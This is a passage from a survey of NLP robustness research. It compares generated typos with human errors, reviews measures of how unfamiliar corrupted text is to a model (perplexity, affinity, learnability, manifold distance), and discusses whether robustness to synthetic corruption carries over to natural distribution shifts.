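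4. It picks one of four errors. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%, because people insert letters less often. A replacement or an extra letter comes from the key immediately to the left or right, so the "t" can become "r" or "y". Two letters change places only if a trained typist uses different hands for them. This allows "docotr" but rules out swapping the "c" and the "t", which both belong to the left hand.
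5. It checks that the word has really changed, halves that word's chance of being picked again, and repeats the process until it has made enough typos.

MulTypo's rules improve on the NoiseQA program in the type and position of errors, but only for typing slips. MulTypo does not alter punctuation, so it cannot produce the apostrophe errors that made up 44% of the Yahoo sample. It also cannot produce the misspelling "warrenty", because "e" is not next to "a" on the keyboard. It deliberately leaves numbers unchanged, which is less realistic, so that a test of typos does not become a test of altered quantities.

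### Whether readers find the errors natural

MulTypo's developers tested it against a naive program that makes the same four kinds of error without regard to keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language each read 30 corrupted sentences, half from each program, and judged whether the typos looked natural. The paper's text mentions seven languages, but its tables of results and participants list twelve.

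In English, people judged 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural on average, against 4.8 for the naive program. Across all twelve languages, the averages were 8.8 and 6.2. MulTypo had a statistically significant advantage in eleven of them. The exception was Arabic, where the naive program scored slightly higher, 6.6 against 6.0, but the difference could be due to chance.

The instructions probably helped MulTypo. They defined natural typos as ones that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard and gave the influence of adjacent keys as an example, so participants who followed them were looking for the feature that distinguishes the two programs. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, at least half of the participants were also non-native speakers with only basic knowledge of the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same instructions, also favoured MulTypo in every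 language.

A more basic gap is that the study included no sentences with human errors. Ten out of 15 is better than five, but the study didn't test how many sentences with real typos the same readers would have accepted. Two thirds of the sentences had typos in 40% or 70% of their words, and participants found both programs' output less natural as the typo rate rose. Even English learners misspelled only about 2.4% of words in the sentences Flachs and colleagues examined.

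*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared unaltered human text with text altered by nine adversarial attacks, programs that search for word replacements that make a model give a wrong answer. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words. In the altered reviews, the replacements had changed a model's verdict on whether the review was positive or negative. The 378 participants knew that a program had replaced words in some of the texts.

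They judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. With equal numbers of both, that is an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of altered reviews they identified ranged from 46.5% for the least conspicuous attack to 68.5% for the most conspicuous, and it rose with the number of replaced words.

Unclear meaning made participants suspect the replacements more often than bad grammar did. They suspected a computer's involvement in 87% of the altered reviews they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest. They suspected it in 45% of the altered reviews where they noticed a grammatical error, compared with 73% of those where they noticed none. Perhaps they took bad grammar as a sign of a human author.

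Many of the replacements also changed the correct label. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks, the figure was 55.4%, little better than chance. Training on the altered reviews with their original labels would therefore often violate the assumption that the changes preserve the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only successful attacks, whose replacements are probably unusual. Common synonyms picked at random might arouse less suspicion. The researchers also left out letter-level attacks on the grounds that people spot them easily, but a reader can spot a typo without finding it unnatural. Moradi and Samwald's 20 participants judged that 94% of the texts with letter edits, repeated words or wrong verb forms were understandable and kept the same meaning. Moradi and Samwald did not ask them whether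 a person might have made those errors, and readers can understand a text that nobody would have written.

### Whether models cope better with human-like typos

The MulTypo paper tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general-knowledge questions, arithmetic word problems and translation. The text had typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of its words.

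Scores fell as the typo rate rose, most steeply on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. The Qwen models' average on the arithmetic problems dropped from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70% rate, while their scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at the 10% rate. Larger Gemma models lost less than small ones at the 10% rate (3.7% of their score against 9.9%), but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Including more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not make typos less harmful.

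The paper also reports that MulTypo's errors harm model performance less than naive ones, and suggests that this may be because the pretraining data contained similar human typos. The evidence comes from tests of individual models. For Qwen3-4B, naive typos did more harm on average in every task, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, six of them in reading comprehension and arithmetic.

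A test of Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi added the real Wikipedia typos from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. The table shows the model's scores on two of the five tasks.

| Task and typo rate | Naive typos | Wikipedia typos | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Arithmetic, 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Arithmetic, 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
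| Reading comprehension, 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading comprehension, 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading comprehension, 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

If familiarity from pretraining were the explanation, the Wikipedia typos, which people really made, should be the easiest. Across all five tasks, they were easier than the naive typos in only eight of 15 comparisons. MulTypo's typos were the easiest of the three kinds in 12 of the 15, although *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* describes its results as generally lying between those for the other two. The Wikipedia collection is an imperfect test because it also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, and exposure to typos would not help a model with those.

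MulTypo's rules suggest another explanation. The program never changes the first letter of a word, and it more often changes long words, which remain recognisable after losing a letter. It also leaves numbers unchanged. The paper describes the naive program only as ignoring the keyboard layout, so it is unclear whether that program changes numbers. If it does, it sometimes alters the quantities in an arithmetic problem, leaving the model no way to find the right answer. That could explain why the largest gap in the table, 38.8 against 12.0, is on arithmetic.

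The exposure hypothesis remains plausible because ordinary misspellings occur in web text. Testing it would require counting how often each misspelling appears in a model's training data, then comparing common and rare misspellings of the same words.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, applied MulTypo to newer and larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They are more cautious about what its typos represent, calling them synthetic and saying they do not reproduce the everyday distribution of typing errors. They treat the 70% rate as a stress test.

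### The writer's language and keyboard

Liu and colleagues combined the typos with rewrites from a second program, which gives English prompts grammar and word choices associated with eight first languages, including Arabic, Mandarin and Spanish. The combination usually lowered scores more than either change alone. On tasks with fixed answers, the combined loss was mostly near or below the sum of the separate losses, but on open-ended tasks the pattern varied by model. Someone writing in a second language may well make both kinds of mistake in one sentence, so tests of typos alone can underestimate that person's difficulties. The rewrites are also simulations, and Liu and colleagues do not present them as samples of how any group writes.

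The same typo rate can do much more harm in some languages than in others. With MulTypo at 10%, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but rose by 2.0% in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Their English loss was larger than their losses in German, French or Russian, which contradicts the MulTypo paper's description of English as consistently the most robust language. The harm from machine translation also varies by source language. In NoiseQA, BERT lost 4.7 points on questions machine-translated from German and 13.7 on those from Thai.

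Some errors depend on the software between the keyboard and the text. Many people type Japanese by spelling out the sounds in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" should produce 参加, "participation". If the user swaps the last two letters, "sanak" can come out as 三亜k, which means nothing. A user who types correctly but accepts the wrong suggestion can get 酸化, "oxidation", which has the same pronunciation. A program that edits letters in the finished text, as English typo programs do, would produce neither mistake.

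In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated five kinds of error in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Simulated error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two typed letters change places before conversion | 56.2% |
| A wrong letter before conversion | 54.2% |
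| A wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| An English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in full-width form | 61.0% |

Only the key slips did noticeable harm. The models could usually answer even when a same-sounding word made a phrase nonsensical, as when "currently" became "original sin" in a question about game consoles. However, the method may partly explain why the other errors had almost no effect. The program takes the same-sounding words from a fixed list, and the last two errors affect only Roman letters or digits, which many Japanese questions may not contain.

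Mibayashi and Ohshima did not compare their generated errors with human ones or ask anyone to judge them. Their key slips are in one respect cruder than MulTypo's, since the program replaces a vowel with any vowel and a consonant with any consonant, regardless of where the keys are. Japanese typists see the converted text before they send it, so they would probably notice and correct garbled text such as 三亜k, whereas a wrong but genuine word is easier to miss. If so, real users are least likely to send the errors that did the most harm in the experiment.

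MulTypo simulates only physical keyboards. Its developers acknowledge that touchscreens and autocorrect produce different errors, a limitation that applies in every language. Autocorrect tends to replace a typo with a correctly spelled but wrong word, which letter edits produce only by accident.

Generated errors differ from human ones in rate, type, position and dependence on the writer's language and device. The rate is a single setting that is easy to lower to a realistic level. Rules about word length and letter position can partly correct where errors fall. The mix of error types and its variation between languages are harder to reproduce, because they depend on what people know and how their software changes their typing. Matching them requires samples of real writing from the people who will use the model, and the samples in these studies are small, with three typists in NoiseQA and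 124 errors from Yahoo Answers.

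## How unfamiliar corrupted text is to a model

Comparing generated errors with human writing can show whether they look human, but not how a particular model responds to them. A misspelling may be familiar to a model trained on forum posts but almost new to one trained on encyclopaedia articles. Researchers therefore also use the model to score how unfamiliar a text is. These scores measure different things and often give conflicting results.

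### Perplexity

If a text has T tokens x₁ to x_T, its perplexity under a model p is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

The sentence "The waiter was slow and the food was terrible." is ten tokens long, nine words and a full stop, if the tokenizer keeps every word whole. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If a typo turns "waiter" into "wiater", the tokenizer has to split it into pieces, such as "wi" and "ater". If the model gives these pieces probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, the perplexity of the sentence rises to about 50. It rises further if the typo also makes the next words harder to predict.

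The pieces of a misspelled word can also be rare themselves. In *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The algorithm that builds a tokenizer's vocabulary merges short pieces into longer ones and keeps the intermediate ones, so "sembly" stays in the vocabulary. The model has had little training on it because ordinary text almost always uses "assembly". Errors of this kind in 10,000 questions lowered accuracy by only 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen-3-32B. Removing such leftover tokens from the vocabulary cut the drops to 0.82% and 0.29%, so rare tokens seem to cause more than half of the loss.

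*TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenizers that keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces, because one wrong letter changes their output more. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that corruption added more tokens to the questions that models had answered correctly but now got wrong than to those they still got right.

Averaging over tokens causes two problems. In a text of 100 tokens, the typo in "waiter" would raise the perplexity only from 20 to 22, which is less than the ordinary variation between clean texts. The typo also increases the number of tokens in the short sentence from ten to eleven. Averaging over the original ten would give a perplexity of 74 rather than 50, so a comparison between two corruptions depends partly on how many tokens each produces. We also can't tell from perplexity why a text is improbable.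 A flawless text on an obscure subject can have a higher perplexity than a misspelled one on a common subject.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity on corrupted pretraining text to compare Adam and Muon, two algorithms for adjusting a model's weights during training. Their test set, FineWeb10B-C, consists of held-out pages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They automatically added, deleted, replaced or swapped letters inside words at five levels of severity, and tested every model on the same corrupted text. The table gives the perplexity of GPT-2-type models, averaged over the five levels.

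| Corruption | 124M parameters, Adam | 124M, Muon | 354M, Adam | 354M, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter added | 41.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Neighbouring key | 40.0 | 38.2 | 34.0 | 32.3 |
| Letters swapped | 39.8 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 31.9 |
| Letter deleted | 38.0 | 36.3 | 32.0 | 30.4 |

The corruptions fall in the same order of perplexity for all four models, but the gap between the highest and the lowest is only about 8%. Deletion may score lowest because a shorter string tends to break into fewer pieces. The averages do not show how quickly perplexity rises with severity, and Ruan and colleagues do not give the clean text's perplexity alongside them, so it is unclear how much of a score of 40 comes from the typos. Without that comparison, it is also unclear whether the models trained with Muon score lower because they handle typos better or because they predict all text better.

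### Unusual letters or unusual tokens

A typo changes both the letters and the way the tokenizer splits them. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, separated the two by feeding a model correctly spelled text in unusual pieces, such as "prob" and "able" where the tokenizer would normally produce "probable". The letters are unchanged, but training used only the standard splits. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses the same kind of control, splitting clean text into as many tokens as its misspelled version.

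Jain and colleagues measured how far each change moved the model's internal state. For a given layer, they took the vector computed at the last token of the altered prompt and subtracted the corresponding vector for the original prompt. They tracked the average and spread of this displacement during the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Under both typos and re-splitting, the displacement shrank as training went on, except in the last layer, where the average displacement grew.

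Misspellings in the training data could explain the shrinkage for typos, but not for re-split words, because the model was not trained on those token sequences. It must have learned something about how words are built that also applies to them. Although training made the model less sensitive to re-splitting, its internal states still differed between two splits of the same text.

The exception in the last layer shows that a distance inside a model means little unless the scale of the vectors is also known. According to Jain and colleagues, the last layer's vector is just the previous layer's vector, rescaled, yet the displacement grew in only one of the two layers.

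On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the fine-tuned version of the same model solved fewer problems from re-split prompts than from misspelled ones, no matter how many attempts it was allowed. Splitting alone can therefore do at least as much harm as typos. However, the re-split prompts contained more tokens, so the re-splitting may have been the stronger disturbance.

### Detectors based on density and confidence

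An OOD detector flags an input when its score crosses a threshold. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two detectors. The density-based one uses the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. The confidence-based one uses a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the same data, and flags inputs for which the highest class probability is low:

confidence(x) = max over classes k of p(y = k | x).

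The paper reports results as AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that the detector gives a random OOD text a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution text. A perfect detector scores 100, guessing scores 50, and a score below 50 means the detector tends to rate in-distribution text as more suspicious.

In two of the paper's 14 pairs of datasets, the test texts belong to classes missing from the training data, and confidence was the better detector for both. In the other 12, the source or genre changes but the task stays much the same, and perplexity was better in 11. The paper also tests eight challenge sets, which researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The table shows a selection.

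| In-distribution text | OOD text | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Challenge: pairs built from templates | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Challenge: one word misspelled | 43.9 | 57.7 |
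| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Challenge: "and true is true" added five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Challenge: reviews that people edited to reverse the verdict | 53.5 | 63.7 |

The paper explains the pattern with its distinction between semantic features, which bear on the label, and background features, which do not. If the two are independent, a classifier's probability for label y is proportional to

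p(semantic features | y) × p × p(y).

The middle factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. An ideal classifier's confidence is therefore unaffected by changes in background features, however large. Perplexity responds to changes in both kinds of feature, but other variation in the text can obscure a change in a few decisive words.

Both detectors did poorly on seven of the eight challenge sets, where the better of the two scored between 51.6 and 75.8. Perplexity fails to detect repetition because a language model soon predicts a repeated phrase with near certainty, which makes the text as a whole more probable.

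The result for misspellings is harder to explain. One typo in a pair of sentences barely changes the perplexity, which would explain a score near 50 but not one below it. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on examples from both sets, using only the words in them, and it scored 98.4. That is surprisingly high, since such a classifier can recognise only misspellings that appeared in its training examples. The two sets may differ in some incidental way besides the typos, such as formatting.

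A detector can reliably identify unfamiliar text without predicting whether a classifier will be less accurate on it. Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, but the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). Perplexity separated MNLI from SNLI nearly as well, and in that case the classifier's accuracy dropped by 12.2 points.

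### Affinity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measure unfamiliarity by the mistakes it causes. They train a model m on clean data, alter every example in a clean validation set D once, and compute

affinity = accuracy(m, altered D) − accuracy(m, D).

If a classifier gets 95% of clean reviews right and 80% of misspelled ones, the affinity is −15 points. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the altered data are out of distribution for the model.

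Affinity does not detect shifts in the data that leave a model's predictions unaffected. They illustrate this with two clusters of points, one for each class. Moving both clusters any distance parallel to the model's learned boundary between the classes leaves affinity at zero. They consider this an advantage because the shifts do not affect predictions, but it makes affinity a poor test of whether text resembles the training data. The film-review classifier's affinity on Yelp would be +0.6, although perplexity shows that the two kinds of review are very different.

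The experiments covered 204 alterations of CIFAR-10 and 223 of ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Affinity alone was a poor predictor of which alterations helped training. On CIFAR-10, rotating half the images by 45 degrees and blanking out a square in each image both had affinities below −15 points, yet training with either one raised accuracy on ordinary test images by more than two points.

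They therefore added a second measure, diversity, defined as the final training loss of a model trained on the altered data. This loss is higher when the alterations produce more variety than the model can easily fit. Among alterations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity helped more. Greater diversity also generally helped when affinity was similar, so an alteration to images can be useful even when it is unfamiliar to the model.

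Research on text often uses the same formula under other names. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, measured how much F1 dropped on damaged questions, which is affinity with F1 in place of accuracy. Judged by those drops alone, the program's typos would be much further from BERT's training distribution than human typos, but most of the gap came from the program's higher error rate.

### Learnability

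In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured in four steps how easily a model learns to recognise a corruption.

1. Give each training example a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its real one.
2. Corrupt each example labelled 1 with probability p.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels. Since the labels are random, the corruption is the only clue.
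4. Take the test examples labelled 1 and measure accuracy on them with and without the corruption.

Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies:

learnability = accuracy(corrupted examples) − accuracy(the same examples, uncorrupted).

A model that has learned nothing gets about half right either way, so the difference is zero. A model that recognises the corruption perfectly labels every corrupted example 1 and every clean one 0, so the difference is 100% minus 0%, or 1. Every model reached this maximum when p was 100%. The models differed at low values of p, so Zhang and colleagues combined the results for eight values, from 0.1% to 100%, giving extra weight to the low ones.

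The table shows their combined scores on IMDB film reviews. The pretrained column averages the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. TextRNN is an older recurrent network without comparable pretraining.

| Corruption | Example | Pretrained models | TextRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation doubled | today.. | 1.31 | 2.05 |
| Spaces added or removed | thenand | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | rarw | 1.58 | 1.56 |
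| Random capitals | quiEt | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| Abbreviations | wuz | 1.64 | 2.22 |
| Word order shuffled | quiet would and was | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | wâş | 1.88 | 2.09 |
| Letters replaced by digits | qui3t | 1.93 | 2.46 |

Models that had not trained on a corruption lost more accuracy on it at test time if it was more learnable, meaning easier to recognise. The rank correlation between learnability and the change in accuracy was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.70 on pairs of questions from Quora and −0.82 on Yelp. Training on more learnable corruptions also brought larger gains, but Zhang and colleagues measured those gains only on text with the same corruption.

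This correlation does not show that unfamiliarity causes the loss, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does. The amount of damage could explain both, since heavier damage is easier to spot and leaves less of the text intact. In their twelve-word sample sentence, the keyboard program changes one word, while the program that inserts digits changes nine.

Learnability is also an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a model could recognise typos easily because it has seen many of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models learned doubled punctuation and spacing errors less readily than other corruptions because similar noise occurred in their pretraining data. TextRNN's scores fit this explanation for punctuation, but not for spacing, which the pretrained models recognised much more easily than TextRNN did, or for typos, where the scores are almost equal. The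 models also differ in design, so even the result for punctuation is only suggestive.

### Distance from the embedding manifold

BERT can represent a text as an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, which a classifier then uses to label the text. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) assume that the embeddings of natural texts fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. They call this part a manifold and assume it has several separate pieces.

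To approximate it, they train a generator G to produce vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from the embeddings of natural texts. The generator takes a list of random numbers z and a code c that selects one piece of the manifold. For a new text with embedding t, another network picks the most likely code, cₜ. The method then draws a number of random candidates for z and keeps z*, the one that brings the generator's output closest to t. The projection of t onto the manifold, and its distance from it, are

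t̂ = G(z*, cₜ) and d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖.

Nguyen and Luu computed this distance for the original reviews in the IMDB test set and for two altered versions. In one, an adversarial attack called BERT-Attack replaced up to 10% of the words. In the other, a program replaced the same average share of words with randomly chosen synonyms.

For BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the plotted distances from the manifold were almost the same for the reviews with random synonyms as for the originals. The adversarial versions were clearly further away. So whether changing words moved a text off the manifold depended on which replacements the program used. By this measure, random synonym replacement produces in-distribution text.

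The displacement also seems to contribute to the errors. BERT-Attack cut BERT's accuracy from about 92% to 1.0%. When Nguyen and Luu gave the classifier the projection t̂ instead of t, its accuracy under attack was 33.7%, and its accuracy on clean reviews did not change.

This does not quite establish that the adversarial texts are unnatural as texts. The attack keeps searching until the classifier's prediction changes, and the classifier bases its prediction on the embedding, so the attack, unlike random replacement, selects texts whose embeddings have moved. Some may simply have ended up in the gap between the positive and the negative reviews.

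The distance also depends on how well the generator has learned the manifold, because a poor generator leaves a gap for clean and corrupted text alike. The generator's reconstruction loss, which Nguyen and Luu define in much the same way as the distance, was 3.1 for BERT and 17.7 for RoBERTa, so a distance of 5 could be large for one model and small for the other. The distance does not measure movement along the manifold, so it stays small if an edit turns a positive review into an ordinary negative one. Nguyen and Luu tested only word replacements, so their result does not extend to typos, which change the tokens much more.

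### How the measures disagree about one sentence

The sentence about the waiter shows how these differences arise. Suppose a simple classifier adds up word weights, with −1 for "slow", −3 for "terrible", +1 for "unhurried" and 0 for every other word. If the total is s, the probability of a positive review is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The original sentence has a total of −4, so the classifier labels it negative with 98% confidence.

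To calculate perplexity, we keep the earlier assumptions, with each typo producing the same two improbable pieces. We also assume that each unusual synonym has a probability of 1/200, and that each token in the repeated phrase has a probability of 1/50 the first time and 9/10 after that.

| Version | Perplexity | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 98% | negative (right) |
| Typo in "waiter" | 50 | 98% | negative (right) |
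| Typo in "terrible" | 50 | 73% | negative (right) |
| "unhurried" for "slow", "dire" for "terrible" | 32 | 73% | positive (wrong) |
| "and true is true" added five times | 5 | 98% | negative (right) |

The two typos have similar perplexity, but only the one in "terrible" affects the classifier's confidence. The synonyms have a lower perplexity than either typo, yet they are the only change that makes the classifier wrong. The repeated phrase is the strangest addition to a restaurant review, but the text containing it has the lowest perplexity of all the versions.

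Affinity and learnability are averages over a dataset, so they do not apply to single sentences. Over many sentences like these, harmless typos would have an affinity near zero. They could still be highly learnable, because a model can learn to recognise a typo without being misled by it.

### Unfamiliar text and missing information

Accuracy can also fall because the corruption has removed information needed to answer. Suppose corruption makes 10% of the questions in a test unanswerable, even for an ideal reader, and a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The model can have lost at most 10 points on the unanswerable questions, so it lost at least 5 of the 15 points on questions that were still answerable. Affinity would be −15 whether the fall came from missing information or from the model's difficulty with corrupted text.

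Human readers can stand in for the ideal reader. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people agreed with the original label about 17 percentage points less often on adversarially altered reviews than on unaltered ones. If a model's accuracy fell by the same 17 points on those reviews, it would have done no worse than people, and its affinity would be little evidence that the text was unfamiliar to it.

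Some corruptions cause almost only unfamiliarity or almost only information loss. Re-splitting a correctly spelled word into different tokens removes no information, so any harm must come from the unfamiliar tokens. Deleting "not" from "The doctor did not send the patient home" leaves an ordinary sentence whose perplexity should not be unusually high, but a model that relies on that sentence will get the facts wrong.

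*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) includes one corruption that deletes words and another that shuffles the letters inside a word. The shuffling keeps the first and last letters in place, so the word stays roughly recognisable but its tokens change. The paper sets the rate of both corruptions by the share of original tokens affected, from 10% to 100%. At equal rates, a larger loss from deletion would suggest that missing information is the main problem, while a larger loss from shuffling would suggest that unfamiliar tokens are.

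## Whether robustness to corruption predicts robustness to natural shifts

If corrupted data were a good substitute for natural variation, models that performed well on one would also perform well on the other. Researchers can check this by testing many already trained models on both. In the largest such comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Wang and colleagues restated this finding in their survey of language research and called for more work on how the two kinds of robustness are related in language models.

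### Effective robustness

Better models tend to score higher on every test, so two scores can rise together even if they have nothing else in common. Taori and colleagues remove this effect by comparing each model with others of the same ordinary accuracy. Let x be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, and β(x) the accuracy on the shifted test set that one would expect of a standard model with that score. Then

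effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − β(x).

To estimate β, they took models trained only on ImageNet without any robustness method, converted both accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line:

log[β / (1 − β)] = a + b log[x / (1 − x)].

In an example from the paper, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right (b = 1 and a = −log 2). An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Model A's effective robustness is therefore +8.3 points and model B's is −5.8, although B scores slightly higher on the shifted test.

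A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But ResNet-50, a common image model, was on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames with adversarial training than without it.

### What carried over between image tests

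Taori and colleagues then left out the standard models and measured the correlation between the remaining models' effective robustness on synthetic tests and their effective robustness on natural tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions (blur, noise, fog and others) | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
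|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the test set | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Single video frames, first source | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, second source | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of several similar frames, first source | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of several similar frames, second source | 0.52 | 0.70 |

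Robustness to synthetic shifts carries over little to the photographs, as the usual summary says, but it carries over more to the videos. The highest correlation, 0.84, is for a test that requires a model to classify all of several nearly identical frames correctly. Adversarial training teaches a similar skill, which is to keep giving the right answer when an image changes slightly.

The correlations for ImageNetV2 are low partly because there was hardly any variation for the corruption tests to predict. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and nearly every model's effective robustness lies between −1.4 and 2.1 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because effective robustness reached 29 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and the correlations there were still only 0.35 for corruptions and 0.30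 for attacks. Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, the correlation with corruption robustness was much higher, at 0.76.

The correlation between robustness to corruption and robustness to natural shifts depends heavily on whether ordinary accuracy is controlled for. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues later found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 for similar measures. They attribute the difference partly to ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores, and partly to their more carefully checked videos. Someone choosing between models might still pick the right one with a corruption test, but a test of ordinary accuracy would often work just as well.

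### Why text might behave differently

ObjectNet photographs differ from ImageNet photographs in background and camera angle, which have little to do with fog or pixel noise. But people do make typos, so robustness to generated typos could predict how well a model handles careless writing, even if it predicts nothing about a new topic or genre. The image results loosely fit this idea, since robustness to corruptions correlated better with the video tests, and blur and compression are more common in video than in photographs.

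Image and language models also differ in their pretraining. The standard image models learned only from ImageNet, whereas language models may have learned to handle both generated and human misspellings from web text.

### Question answering under natural shifts

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The study used SQuAD as the ordinary test and 15 other datasets as the shifted ones, including questions about news, Amazon reviews and medical articles. It deliberately left out synthetic changes, so it cannot show whether robustness to corruption predicts robustness to natural shifts.

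Its results resemble the image results. Among fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the average score on the other datasets, whatever the model's design. Two training methods meant to increase robustness, RXF and FreeLB, made no noticeable difference. Both perturb the model's internal word vectors rather than the text, so their failure is weak evidence about whether training on typos would help.

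Models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, had higher effective robustness. The best of these did about as well on the other datasets as the model with the highest SQuAD score, despite scoring over ten points lower on SQuAD. This difference partly comes from how effective robustness is measured, since a model that has never trained on SQuAD has no special advantage there to lose on other datasets.

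### A benchmark with one corrupted dataset

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks. Each task has one dataset for training and ordinary testing and three for testing under a shift. Only one of the 20, AdvCivil, consists of text that a program damaged with typos and distracting sentences. It is used to test the detection of toxic comments, as are two other shifted datasets, Implicit Hate, which contains tweets, and ToxiGen, which GPT-3 generated.

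Yuan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models, varying model size, the amount of training data, training length and the number of adjustable parameters. As accuracy on ordinary comments rose, accuracy on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen also rose, but accuracy on AdvCivil fell. They suggest that models learn superficial cues that work on ordinary comments but that the attacks remove.

The mix of labels is another possible explanation. The table gives accuracies from the paper for three models. Only the last model was fine-tuned on the ordinary comments.

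| Model | Ordinary comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, instructions only | 10.6 | 80.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt | 89.7 | 20.2 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 87.2 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 68.8 |

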